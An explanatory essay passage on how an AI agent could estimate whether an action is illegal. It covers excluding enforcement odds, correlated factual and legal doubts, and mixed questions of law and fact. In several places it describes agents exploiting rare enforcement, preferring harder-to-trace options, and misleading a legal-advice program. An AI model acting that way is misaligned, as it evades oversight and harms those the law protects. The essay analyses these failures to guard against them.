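If inspectors act on only 1% of violations, the probability of a sanction can't rise above 0.01. An agent with a higher cut-off will then accept every action of that kind, including ones it is certain are illegal. The same happens whenever the enforcement rate is below the cut-off.

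O'Keefe and colleagues reach a similar position in their 2025 article, but they rule out less. Besides the bribery, hidden evidence and pardons covered earlier, they would stop an agent from counting on intimidating judges or jurors, or on committing perjury. All of these involve the agent's own influence on the result. O'Keefe and colleagues don't mention violations that go unnoticed, although going unnoticed doesn't make conduct lawful either. The pardon is especially relevant because a president can grant one lawfully, yet it is still excluded because it spares the offender without changing what the law required.

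If Holmes meant the narrower prediction, he and O'Keefe disagree much less than their reputations suggest. Both would ask what a court would do with the case in front of it, but they would still differ over a court that makes mistakes. For the loading bay, Holmes would give the tribunal's 28%, because he wants to know what courts do "in fact", while O'Keefe would give the 30% for a fully informed court.

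The idealized version has drawbacks. No real court knows everything, so an evaluator can't simply compare the estimates with case results. An agent that takes advice from a separate legal program might also mislead that program about the facts, a weakness O'Keefe acknowledged. He wanted the advice to cover the expected legal downsides as well as their probability. Severity is useful for deciding how careful to be, but it belongs in the cut-off rather than the estimate, as with murder and jaywalking.

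### How tax advisers and accountants separate the questions

Under section 10.37 of the US Treasury's rules for tax practitioners, an adviser giving written advice on a federal tax matter may not consider the chance that the IRS won't audit the return, or won't raise the matter if it does.

The rule makes a large difference to the advice. Suppose a deduction has a 20% chance of surviving a challenge, and the authority audits that type of return 1% of the time. Even if every audit catches the deduction, the taxpayer's chance of losing it is only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%. An adviser who said "you have a 99.2% chance of keeping this money" would be correct, but the rule requires her to evaluate the deduction on its 20% chance of surviving a challenge.

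A Treasury regulation, section 1.6662-4, takes the same approach to penalties. A taxpayer who substantially understates her tax can often avoid a 20% penalty on the shortfall if she had "substantial authority" for her position. A position with enough legal support can meet this standard even if it is probably wrong, but the chance of escaping an audit doesn't count toward it.

Accounting rules for income taxes follow a similar principle. Under the US standard, ASC 740-10, a company presumes that the tax authority will examine its position with full knowledge of all relevant information. It can record a tax benefit only if the position is more likely than not to survive on its technical merits. Under the international interpretation, IFRIC 23, companies also assume that the authority will examine whatever it has a right to examine and will know everything related to it. These assumptions are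 very close to O'Keefe's idealized dispute, and companies apply them whenever they prepare their accounts.

Accountants do count the chance of a claim when they apply ASC 450-20, which covers possible losses, including those from claims that nobody has made yet. For example, a company may suspect that it has infringed a patent whose owner shows no sign of having noticed. The company first judges whether the owner will probably make a claim. If not, it doesn't have to record or disclose a loss. If so, it then judges how likely it is to lose and how much that would cost.

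This method also avoids multiplying probabilities. If a company has a 40% chance of facing a claim and a 95% chance of losing it, multiplying gives a 38% chance of loss. Under ASC 450-20, the company stops at the first step because a claim isn't probable, so it never uses the 95%.

The two treatments differ because they serve different purposes. Taxpayers have to work out and report what they owe without being asked, so the chance of an audit doesn't affect what they owe. A patent owner usually has to make a claim before the company pays anything, and readers of the accounts want to know whether the owner will. An agent asked whether a transfer is legal is in the tax adviser's position. If the same agent later prepares the company's accounts, it should estimate the chance of a claim, which is consistent with leaving out the chance of enforcement when judging legality.

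These rules show that professionals can keep the two probabilities apart in ordinary work, even when the client would much prefer the combined figure. They don't prove that enforcement is irrelevant to every decision. After the adviser gives her 20% estimate, her client may privately consider the odds of an audit, and plenty of clients probably do.

### Rules that nobody expected to enforce in full

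Many rules are tolerable partly because officials enforce them only some of the time. If the estimate leaves out enforcement and millions of agents refuse every action that is probably unlawful, the effect will be much like perfect enforcement. A rule that officials have mostly ignored could suddenly govern everyone's behavior.

Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed this problem. Lawfare notes that drivers can support traffic laws and still resent a system that catches every breach. One of its examples is a speed camera on Zurich's Langstrasse, which the city scrapped after it had issued millions in fines. Lawfare also cites research on what would happen if regulators went from selective to comprehensive automated monitoring under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Rarely enforced rules could start to have real effects, even where legislators never intended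 them to be used so aggressively.

Ignoring enforcement may make an agent wrong about the law as well as annoying. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials sometimes adopt rules that neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to apply in full, because broad rules are easier to write and administer. Incomplete enforcement is then part of the design, and on this view an agent that obeys the full text imposes a stricter regime than lawmakers intended.

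One reply is that the objection applies to how an agent should use the estimate, not to the estimate itself. A van doing 71 where the limit is 70 is almost certainly breaking the law. If the agent reports a 99% chance that it is, the manager can still decide that one mile an hour over the limit is acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want agents to follow literally every law, which they think may well be too burdensome. Lawfare reports that agents probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws, judging by the literature on perfect enforcement. Developers and lawmakers could choose which laws bind an agent and set a higher cut-off for minor ones.

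This reply leaves whoever sets the cut-offs with the difficult job of deciding which violations society tolerates, and that person will probably look at enforcement to do it. But they can write the decision down and defend it, and others can challenge it. An agent that multiplies by the enforcement rate makes the same decision separately for each action, without anyone seeing it.

A stronger reply, and I think the decisive one, is that low enforcement rates aren't limited to the rules people want to relax.

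Police may ignore a van speeding at 71 because they don't mind, but they miss most bribes because the people involved hide them. Reducing the estimated chance that an act is illegal because enforcement is rare treats both cases alike, and the reduction is largest for the offenses that victims are least able to discover.

The problem is clearest in government. Lawfare lists several reasons why punishment after the fact restrains officials less than private citizens, including immunity from lawsuits, the prospect of pardons and the government's greater resources. This weakness is why supporters of law-following AI want AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders. If an agent included the chance of enforcement in its estimate, it would rate an unlawful order as safest where nobody else is likely to stop it.

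### When non-enforcement is evidence of what the law means

Official practice can still legitimately affect a legality estimate. If an agency knows about some conduct and leaves it alone because it thinks the law permits it, that is evidence about the law. The agent should lower the interpretive probability of a violation, but shouldn't lower the estimate again for the chance of escaping punishment.

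The drums show how much depends on what the inspectors knew. Before looking at official practice, the agent puts the chance that the rule covers the transfer at 0.5, assuming the drums contain solvent. It then learns that inspectors once examined an identical transfer and took no action. Suppose inspectors act on 60% of the violations they actually examine, and never act against lawful transfers. If the rule covers such transfers, the chance of no action was 0.4. If it doesn't, the chance was 1. The new interpretive probability is

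(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

and the violation probability falls from 0.30 to about 0.17.

Now suppose the agent knows only that an identical transfer took place and that nothing happened afterwards. Inspectors act on just 10% of violations, so the chance of no action was 0.9 even if the rule covered the transfer. The lack of action is very weak evidence about what the rule covers, because the agency probably never looked at the transfer. It lowers the interpretive probability only to 0.47 and the violation probability to 0.28.

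Suppose twenty transfers draw no enforcement. If each had its own separate chance of attracting an inspector, the agent could multiply 0.9 by itself twenty times to get 0.12, which would push the interpretive probability down to 11%. But if no inspector ever visits this broker, the agent learns about as much from all twenty transfers as from one.

The accounting standard for income taxes makes this distinction. A company can't count on the authority failing to examine its return, but it does take account of the authority's past practices when they are widely understood. In one of the standard's examples, a company immediately deducts the cost of any equipment under $2,000, although the tax law sets no such threshold. The company can consider the authority's known practice of accepting policies like this, because it expects the authority to see the deduction and agree, not to overlook it.

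An agent therefore needs to ask why officials haven't acted. A published statement that the agency considers reuse lawful is good evidence that it is. A statement that the agency considers reuse unlawful but has other priorities suggests a low enforcement probability and, if anything, a higher interpretive probability that reuse is unlawful. A small budget is evidence only about enforcement. The agent should also be careful with enforcement rates from official records, since they may already reflect the officials' view of the merits.

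Even a long and well-known history of non-enforcement can mislead. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 and almost never prosecuted anyone for it. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban, partly because of that record. Later that year Estelle Griswold opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and the police arrested her within two weeks. The state courts upheld her conviction. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1965 on constitutional grounds, not because the law had fallen into disuse. Anyone who had used the lack of prosecutions to estimate what the statute meant or how safe it was to break would have been badly wrong.

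### A gate before the weighing

An agent can take the chance of enforcement into account without multiplying it into a legality estimate. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for simulated people who sometimes have to break rules, for example by crossing at a red light to escape a fire. A language model scores each situation from 1 to 100 on five factors: the risk of detection and punishment, how many people nearby are obeying the rule, how strongly others would disapprove, the benefit of breaking it, and "legitimacy". The legitimacy score depends on whether the violation is necessary, whether it is the smallest one that would work, and whether a lawful alternative exists.

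Each simulated person has a legitimacy threshold. Anyone whose legitimacy score for breaking a rule falls below their threshold must obey the rule, however large the benefit and however small the risk of detection. The model weighs the other four scores only when the legitimacy score is above the threshold. The language model sets the thresholds from short character descriptions, and they range from 40 for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgment to 75 for a retired teacher. Carlos, an AI scientist, has a threshold of 65. His legitimacy score for breaking a traffic rule is 8 before a café fire, 91 when the fire is two tiles away on the map, and 11 after it is out.

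Yehia and colleagues ran each scenario five times in a simulated town. In one, commuters who were 15 minutes late for a meeting saw other people jaywalk. With GPT-4o, an older language model, the commuters jaywalked 4% of the time under the full design and 58% of the time under a standard design for simulated people. With the gate removed but all five scores kept, they jaywalked 39% of the time. Removing the gate also raised the rate at which people fleeing the fire broke unrelated rules from 2% to 21%.

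Those results suggest that giving a model the right considerations and trusting it to balance them isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about enforcement in particular, because Yehia and colleagues attribute the extra jaywalking mainly to the influence of other pedestrians and didn't test a version without the detection score. They also used only one family of traffic scenarios, with rules written by hand.

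*PAVE* also addresses a different question from a legality estimate, because its simulated people already know that crossing at a red light breaks the rule and are deciding whether to do it anyway. Their scores aren't probabilities, and a high legitimacy score means that breaking the rule is justified, not necessarily that it is lawful. Detection still matters a great deal once the gate is open. During the fire, people broke the rules 5% of the time within three tiles of a traffic officer and 65% of the time more than twelve tiles away. Some of that difference is proper obedience, since the officers were telling people to hold back. But a design that imitates human behavior will also imitate people's tendency to obey more when police are nearby.

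The manager could adapt this structure by setting a gate at a violation probability of 20%. The drum transfer starts at 30%, so the agent refuses it without considering the 3%. If the agent then learns that inspectors examined an identical transfer and took no action, its estimate falls to 17% and the transfer passes the gate. Only then would the agent estimate the expected fine, using an enforcement probability that reflects the inspectors' decision.

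A gate doesn't remove the incentive to hide things. If two transfers each have a 15% chance of being illegal, an agent that minimizes expected fines will choose the one that is harder to trace, because its expected fine is lower. The manager can prevent this by having the agent report the expected fine for her budget but forbidding it to prefer an option because inspectors are less likely to notice it.

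## When the three doubts are correlated

When the agent learned that inspectors had examined an identical transfer and taken no action, it lowered both its probability that the rule covered the transfer and its probability of a fine if the rule did. Doubts about facts, law and enforcement are often correlated in this way. The chain rule accounts for this by conditioning each probability on the ones before it, but an agent may take its three figures from unrelated sources, such as a purchase database, a legal memo and a table of inspection statistics. If each figure is estimated without regard to the others, their product can be badly wrong.

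The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a Los Angeles jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of a 1964 robbery on the strength of a calculation that treated correlated probabilities as independent. The prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume probabilities for six features of the couple, including 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard and 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache. Multiplying all six gave 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The figures had no reliable source, and multiplying them would have been wrong anyway, because men with beards often have mustaches too.

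### How far off the product can be

To apply this to the drums, the agent needs a legal question that has an answer whether or not they contain solvent. Let R be the event that a court would read "waste" broadly enough to include solvent sent away for reuse. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the drums contain solvent at 0.6 without thinking about the law, and the chance of R at 0.5 without thinking about these drums. The transfer breaks the rule only if the drums contain solvent and R is true.

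Picture 100 equally likely possibilities. The drums contain solvent in 60 of them, and the court reads the rule broadly in 50. Since 60 and 50 add up to 110, the two groups must share at least 10 possibilities. They can't share more than 50, the size of the smaller group. The chance of a violation is therefore anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. For any two events with probabilities p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

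These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They hold however the events are related, and any tighter limits require an assumption about that relationship.

For rare events, the upper bound can be thousands of times higher than the product. Sally Clark's two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998, and a British court tried her for murder. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The upper bound for two deaths is 1 in 8,543. The right figure was probably between the two, because genetic or environmental factors may make a family prone to these deaths. The jury convicted Clark, but an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

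The chance that at least one of two events happens lies between the larger of their probabilities and the sum of the two, capped at 1. The shipment had a 0.3 chance of breaking the waste rule and a 0.2 chance of breaking the rule on transport papers, so its chance of breaking at least one is between 0.3 and 0.5. Assuming independence gave 0.44, but the correct figure is lower if the two violations tend to happen together. A positive correlation therefore raises the chance that all the conditions of one rule hold, but lowers the chance of breaking at least one of several rules.

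Sometimes the agent only needs to know the direction of the relationship. The manager refuses anything with more than a 20% chance of being illegal, and the range from 10% to 50% includes values on both sides of that cut-off. But if she is confident that the presence of solvent wouldn't make a court read the rule more narrowly, the probability can't be below 30%, and the agent should refuse the transfer without estimating how strong the relationship is.

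### A formula for two yes-or-no events

If the agent can estimate the correlation r between the two events, it can calculate a single figure:

P(both) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the correlation is zero, only the product, pq, remains. For the drums, the square root is √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.245. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.245, or about 0.07, which raises the violation probability from 0.30 to about 0.37.

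Few lawyers could say whether a correlation is 0.3 or 0.5, but they can estimate the two conditional probabilities that it implies. If r is 0.3, a court would read the rule broadly 62% of the time when the drums contain solvent and 32% of the time when they don't. The agent could ask for the first probability directly and use the chain rule, multiplying it by the 0.6 probability that the drums contain solvent. The formula is most useful for testing how much it matters to assume independence.

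Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, take the formula from a 1995 article on credit analysis and warn that some correlations are impossible. If two events have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, their correlation must be between −0.327 and 0.763. Putting −1 into the formula gives a negative probability, −0.123. For the drums the limits are about −0.82 and 0.82, which give the Fréchet bounds of 0.10 and 0.50. If someone enters a correlation outside the possible range, the paper's method returns the nearest bound.

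The method also works with ranges. The agent earlier accepted probabilities of 0.4 to 0.8 for the solvent and 0.3 to 0.7 for the law, which gave a violation probability of 12% to 56%. If the correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, the top of the range rises to about 61%. If the agent knows nothing about the correlation, the range is 0% to 70%.

Engineers have the same problem when they estimate how often a machine will fail. In an example about a pressure tank, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculate a failure probability of at most about 0.00004 if the faults are independent. With no assumption about how the faults are related, the probability could be as high as 0.00019, nearly five times as much.

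The agent shouldn't use the formula on probabilities that are already conditional. If its 0.5 was the chance that the law forbids the transfer assuming the drums contain solvent, the right answer is 0.30, and adding 0.07 would count the correlation twice.

### Why the doubts move together

Sympathetic or shocking facts can change how a court reads the law. Some of this is legitimate, since a judge who considers the purpose of a waste rule may read it more broadly when the waste is poisonous. But judges also seem to respond to facts with no legal bearing. Researchers asked several hundred American judges about a man who pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport. Most had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card, while federal judges answered a similar question about sentencing. When the man was a father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant, 44% ruled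 that it was forgery, compared with 60% when he was working for a drug cartel that wanted to track down a thief.

About half the judges saw each version, so this difference amounts to a correlation of roughly 0.16, which would raise the estimate for the drums from 0.30 to 0.34. The same researchers asked other judges whether a jail could strip-search everyone it admitted. When the plaintiff was a student protester, 84% ruled against the policy, compared with 50% when he was a violent robber. When the plaintiff sued on behalf of a class, the gap narrowed to 65% against 51%. Judges may be less influenced by one person's story when they have to think about everyone else the ruling will affect.

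Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found a larger effect in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between two defendants whose differences were legally irrelevant, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendants' characteristics. An agent that learned about courts from published opinions would have trouble noticing their influence.

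Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, also conclude from a review of research that judges favor sympathetic litigants, although judges sometimes resist errors that other people make. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the result, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Sympathy probably influences decisions in some kinds of case, but an agent has no good basis for applying one fixed correlation to every kind.

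This influence, like a jury's readiness to ignore a good defense, belongs in a forecast of the verdict but not in the violation probability, at least if the law already has an answer.

A language model may leave out the influence of sympathy without anyone deciding that it should. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the tribunal experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, and changing the prompts didn't make it behave more like the judges. Law students resemble the model more than they resemble judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), 91 students at elite US law schools responded to the law but not to sympathy.

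In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said the pattern had held in further experiments. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to what actually moves judges. Such a model could be good at working out what the law requires but still underestimate how much a shocking fact will change a court's reading of it.

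Authorities also tend to prefer clear and serious cases. An inspector with time for only one prosecution has good reason to pick one she expects to win. In England and Wales, official policy normally requires prosecutors to have a realistic prospect of conviction before they charge anyone. They must then decide whether a prosecution is in the public interest, which depends partly on how serious the offense is. The enforcement probability will therefore often be highest where the violation probability is high.

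That policy shows the direction of the relationship but not its size. Measuring that would require a count of the violations that inspectors missed or chose to ignore, sorted by how clear and serious they were, and official records rarely contain one. The relationship can also be reversed, because people who know their conduct is plainly illegal have the most reason to hide it. The clearest bribery may therefore be harder to detect than a borderline gift.

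A missing document can leave both the facts and the law in doubt. Suppose the agent can't find the log showing where the drums came from. If they came from the cleaning line, there is a 0.9 chance that they contain solvent, and a 0.8 chance that the rule covers it because the solvent has been used. If they came from the storeroom, there is a 0.3 chance of solvent and a 0.2 chance that the rule covers it. The agent thinks the two origins are equally likely. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30. The correct violation probability is

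0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.39

Arithmetic alone shows that a missing document can have this effect, but how often it does so in real legal questions is unknown. The effect is probably common where the law depends on someone's purpose or an object's history, because the same records often help to prove both what happened and how the law classifies it.

### When one model makes all three estimates

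Using one language model for all three estimates can make them move together for reasons unrelated to the drums. Suppose the correct estimates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, but an alarming word in the manager's request makes the model raise each by 20%, to 0.72, 0.60 and 0.12. The violation probability, which is the product of the first two, rises from 0.30 to 0.43. The sanction probability, which is the product of all three, rises from 0.03 to 0.052, an error of 73%.

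Unrelated errors often cancel. If the factual probability is a fifth too high and the interpretive probability is a fifth too low, their product is 0.72 × 0.40 = 0.288, close to the correct 0.30. Shared errors can't cancel this way. Even if the model is as likely to be a fifth too low on all three probabilities as a fifth too high, its sanction probabilities will be 12% too high on average, because the high errors add more to the product than the low errors take away.

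Shared error is different from dependence between the events themselves. A perfect estimator would have no shared error, but would still have to account for dependence if solvent makes a court more likely to read the rule broadly. Adding a correlation to the formula can't remove shared error, and would push an estimate that is already too high even higher.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues make a related distinction between two "levels of dependence". The lower level is the correlation between the events, and the upper level is the relationship between the uncertainties about their probabilities. They write that analysts generally assume independence at the upper level, although a relationship there can change the result as much as a correlation between the events. For example, the ends of the agent's 12% to 56% range are unlikely if separate experts with unrelated errors supplied the two starting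 ranges, but much more likely if one overcautious or overconfident model supplied both.

There is no direct evidence on whether these three estimates share errors. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) covers one possible cause, the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone affects unrelated judgments about them. A model with this bias might rate a respected company's drums as less likely to contain solvent, its legal position as stronger and inspectors as less likely to pursue it. To test for shared errors, researchers would need to collect one model's estimates of all three probabilities for many actions with known outcomes and check whether the errors are correlated.

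A developer could run a simpler test by changing a detail that should make no difference, such as how politely the manager writes her request. If all three estimates rise or fall together, they share an error. Using a different model for each estimate may help, but models trained on similar text may have similar biases. Checking each probability separately against outcomes is more reliable where outcomes are available.

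### Scenario tables

When the events are related, the agent can work through each scenario separately, as it did for used and unopened solvent. Suppose the agent considers a company's transfers equally likely to be clear cases, which are probably illegal, or unclear ones, which are probably lawful.

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Violation probability | Enforcement probability, given a violation | Contribution to the sanction probability |
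|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Murky | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The sanction probability is 0.135 + 0.001 = 0.136. An agent that averaged each column first would multiply a violation probability of 0.5 by an enforcement probability of 0.16 and get 0.08, which is about two-fifths too low.

The 0.5 is correct, but the 0.16 is wrong because it gives clear and unclear cases equal weight, when nine out of ten violations are clear. The correct enforcement rate for violations is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 0.136 again. An agent that reports only the probability of a violation can ignore this problem, because the correlation here is between violations and enforcement.

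If people hide their clearest violations, the enforcement rates might be reversed, at 0.02 for clear cases and 0.3 for murky ones. The averages and their product of 0.08 stay the same, but the correct sanction probability falls to 0.024. Multiplying the same two averages can therefore give an estimate that is much too low or much too high, and the agent can't tell which from the averages alone.

The simple product needs two numbers from the agent, but the table needs five: the chance of a clear case, two violation probabilities and two enforcement probabilities. If the agent also splits the violation probability into fact and law, two scenarios need seven numbers and four scenarios need fifteen. The added numbers can change the estimate a good deal. If only 30% of transfers are clear cases, the sanction probability drops from 0.136 to 0.082.

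The agent also has to choose scenarios that differ in several of the probabilities at once, as the cleaning line and the storeroom did. Dividing the drums by color would add work without removing any dependence. If clear cases range from careless paperwork to deliberate dumping, the agent may need to split them again.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network serves the same purpose when there are too many connections for a convenient table. It is a diagram in which each uncertain question is a node, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly influences. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its possible answers for each combination of answers at the nodes pointing to it.

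A small network for the drums would start with their origin. Arrows would run from the origin to whether the drums contain solvent and whether the rule covers it. Arrows would also run to enforcement from the origin and from whether the transfer breaks the rule. This network needs seven probabilities: one for the origin and two each for solvent, the law and enforcement. Four yes-or-no questions with no structure would need fifteen.

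The advantage over a simple product shows when the agent learns something. Suppose a laboratory finds solvent. An agent that treats fact and law as independent will now put the violation probability at 0.5. In the network, the result also makes it more likely that the drums came from the cleaning line, since

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The violation probability becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The chemical test has changed the agent's view of the law as well as the facts. People who revise a forecast by hand can easily forget to update their view of the law, but software for these networks does it automatically.

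The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a network that Fenton and Neil built for the Sally Clark case. An arrow from the cause of the first son's death to the cause of the second's allows for the dependence between the deaths that Meadow left out. The probability of guilt starts at about 8%. Bruising on both boys and no sign of disease in either raise it to 70%, which still isn't enough for a conviction. Evidence from the appeal that the first son had been ill lowers it to less than 0.5%.

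The calculations are exact, but the network's tables and arrows come from someone's judgment. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Because the drum network has no arrow from the contents to the law, once the agent knows the origin, finding solvent doesn't change its estimate of how a court will read the rule. If judges react to the danger itself, the network needs that arrow and more probabilities to go with it. If one biased model fills in every table, the network will combine the model's errors without correcting them.

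## Questions that mix law and fact

One of the distributor's drums leaks, and another invented rule says a company must notify the regulator "promptly" after it discovers a leak. The manager wants to send the notice next Friday, after a laboratory has tested the soil. The agent has to estimate the probability that waiting would break the rule. It doesn't know exactly how long the delay will be, because nobody dated the entry in the leak log. But even if it knew the delay would be 11 days and had read every case on "promptly", it might still not know whether 11 days was prompt.

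A mixed question of law and fact asks whether established facts satisfy a legal standard. The name is confusing because, as Newman (2026) points out in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, it could also refer to the factual and legal questions together, with or without the step of applying the law to the facts. Newman, a federal appeals judge, says that American federal courts usually use it to mean only that last step.

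### Why "promptly" is neither fact nor law

In a car accident case, both sides may agree on how fast each car was going, who turned and who hit whom, but the jury still has to decide whether the driver took reasonable care. The jurors aren't finding out what happened or setting a rule for other drivers, because the next accident will be different. Warner (2022), an Arizona trial judge, calls this kind of decision an "evaluative determination" in *All Mixed Up About Statutes*. He says a statute probably requires one whenever it uses a word like "reasonable", "prompt" or "necessary".

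The word "substantial" is similarly hard to apply. In Georgia, a relative who wants a court to order visits with a child may need to show a "substantial preexisting relationship". Warner imagines a relative who has seen the child once a year, at Christmas, for six years. Even if nobody disputes the facts of those visits, a dictionary definition of "substantial" doesn't settle whether six are enough.

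The earlier question about the drums, whether "waste" covers solvent sent away for reuse, is instead a choice between two meanings, and a court that chose one would settle it for every similar shipment. Warner compares statutes like this to digital signals because they sort cases into a limited number of kinds. For example, a Virginia court had to decide whether an inmate at a city farm was a "prisoner" under a ban on cell phones. It ruled that the term covered anyone held in a state or local correctional facility.

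Other statutes use terms that are a matter of degree. A federal law applies to people who "regularly" collect debts, and Warner asks whether it would cover someone who works one day a year but contacts 10,000 debtors that day. A court can list factors to consider, but it can't classify every possible pattern of debt collection in advance.

One case can need both kinds of decision. In a dispute between neighbors in Washington state, the court first held that trees could be a "structure" built out of spite if someone had arranged them artificially. It then deferred to the trial judge's finding that a stand of cypresses was a spite structure but a stand of poplars wasn't.

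An agent can include the step of applying the law to the facts in its interpretive probability, which takes the facts as given. But this works only if those facts are stated without applying the legal standard, as in "the delay was 11 days". If the agent's factual question is "was the notice late?", the factual probability already includes the legal standard.

### How courts divide these questions

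Courts argue about mixed questions mainly because they have to decide how closely an appeals court should check a trial court's answer. An appeals court normally decides questions of law afresh. It leaves findings of fact alone unless it finds a clear error.

The US Supreme Court gave the usual definition of a mixed question in a footnote to *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982). The case was about whether a seniority system at a railcar plant was intended to discriminate against Black workers. As Newman recounts, the Court admitted that it had sometimes deferred on mixed questions and sometimes not. It didn't have to choose, because it held that intent to discriminate was purely a question of fact.

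The U.S. Supreme Court classified a mixed question as mostly factual in *U.S. Bank Nat. v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018). A bankrupt company needed a creditor who wasn't an "insider" to consent to its reorganization plan. Robert Rabkin, who had bought a claim against the company from its owner, was in a relationship with one of the owner's board members. The Court separated the legal test for an insider and the basic facts from the mixed question, which was whether Rabkin and the owner had dealt with each other like strangers. It held unanimously that how much an appeals court should defer to a lower court's answer to a mixed question depends on whether answering it takes "primarily legal or factual work". Because this question was mostly factual, the Court let the bankruptcy court's answer stand.

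Four justices also questioned whether the lower courts had used the right legal test, according to ABI's *Supreme Court Says Insider Status Is Reviewed for Clear Error*. An agent that gave only a single probability that Rabkin was an insider would have hidden this doubt, which is important to report separately because a new test would affect many other creditors.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed a jury's finding that Google made fair use of code from Oracle's Java platform. The Court deferred to the jury on the underlying facts but decided for itself whether they amounted to fair use, concluding that they did. It added that the *Lakeridge* test applies when a question "can be reduced no further". Newman says it isn't entirely clear what that phrase means.

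The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) concerned a rule that gives veterans the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a disability claim is in "approximate balance". One doctor had diagnosed Joshua Bufkin with post-traumatic stress disorder, two had concluded that he didn't have it, and a fourth thought the question was debatable. Officials first decided how much weight each piece of evidence deserved, which was a question of fact. They then decided whether the two sides roughly balanced, which was at most a mixed question. The Court held 7–2 that the second decision was also mainly factual, so a reviewing court should overturn it only for clear error.

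Canada's Supreme Court had adopted a similar approach in *Housen v. Nikolaisen* (2002), a case about a municipality that hadn't put a warning sign on a dangerous curve. Canadian appeals courts defer to the trial judge on mixed questions unless they can separate out a legal mistake. For example, if the law requires a judge to consider four factors and she considers only three, she has in effect applied the wrong law, so the appeals court need not defer to her. The Court voted five to four to restore the trial judge's finding that the municipality was negligent.

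The label can also change with its purpose. In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether courts could review a ruling that deporting a man wouldn't cause his son extreme hardship. They could do so only if the case raised a question of law. The Court called hardship a mixed question and "therefore" a question of law, even though answering it required close attention to the facts. Newman thinks *Bufkin* rejected this language. But the two decisions may be compatible, because *Wilkinson* was about whether a court could review the ruling, while *Bufkin* was about how much a court should defer.

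These rules affect whose opinion an agent should predict when it is predicting a court. In a California case that Warner describes, a victim couldn't see out of one eye for two days, had blurred vision for two weeks and still had bruises three months later. The trial judge called this "serious bodily injury". The appeals court thought it was a close call but let the decision stand, and it would probably have let the opposite decision stand too. An agent assessing a standard like this should therefore think mostly about the first judge or jury, although the jury's conclusion matters much less for fair use.

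### Whether the line is real

Legal scholars disagree about whether there is a line between law and fact for courts to find. Pardo and Allen argue in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2017, a working-paper version of an article first published in 2003) that there isn't. They say the labels "law" and "fact" only allocate decisions, and that the allocation depends on the relationship between judges and juries, the conventional meanings of the words, and whether a matter is general or highly specific. One of their arguments is that a court that decides a legal question is finding a fact, namely what the law is.

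The treatment of police searches gives them some support. Deciding whether the police had "reasonable suspicion" takes much the same judgment as deciding whether a driver took "reasonable care", but American appeals courts decide the first question afresh and defer to the trial court on the second. Warner sees no analytical difference between the two and attributes the different treatment to policy, mainly the need to apply constitutional rights consistently. Newman similarly suggests that courts want a clear standard to guide the police but see less need for one in negligence cases.

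Warner (2005), in *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions*, rejects Pardo and Allen's conclusion. He thinks that finding out what happened, stating a rule for future cases and judging one person's conduct are different mental tasks, and that courts can tell them apart. He objects to the label "mixed" because it covers several kinds of question. Sometimes a "mixed" question is just several separate questions. In a divorce, for example, a husband's income depends on which payments he received and which of them legally count as income. Warner also concedes that the dispute may not matter much, since Pardo and Allen accept that there may be practical reasons to keep the distinction.

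Other critics would also keep some version of the distinction between law and fact. Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, proposes distinguishing legal from non-legal facts, which she says is relevant specifically from a legal point of view because the law attaches different consequences to each. Newman insists that the factual and legal parts of a mixed question "remain distinct" and don't blend the way gin and vermouth do in a martini. He also regards applying a standard to the facts as a legal task, however many facts it involves.

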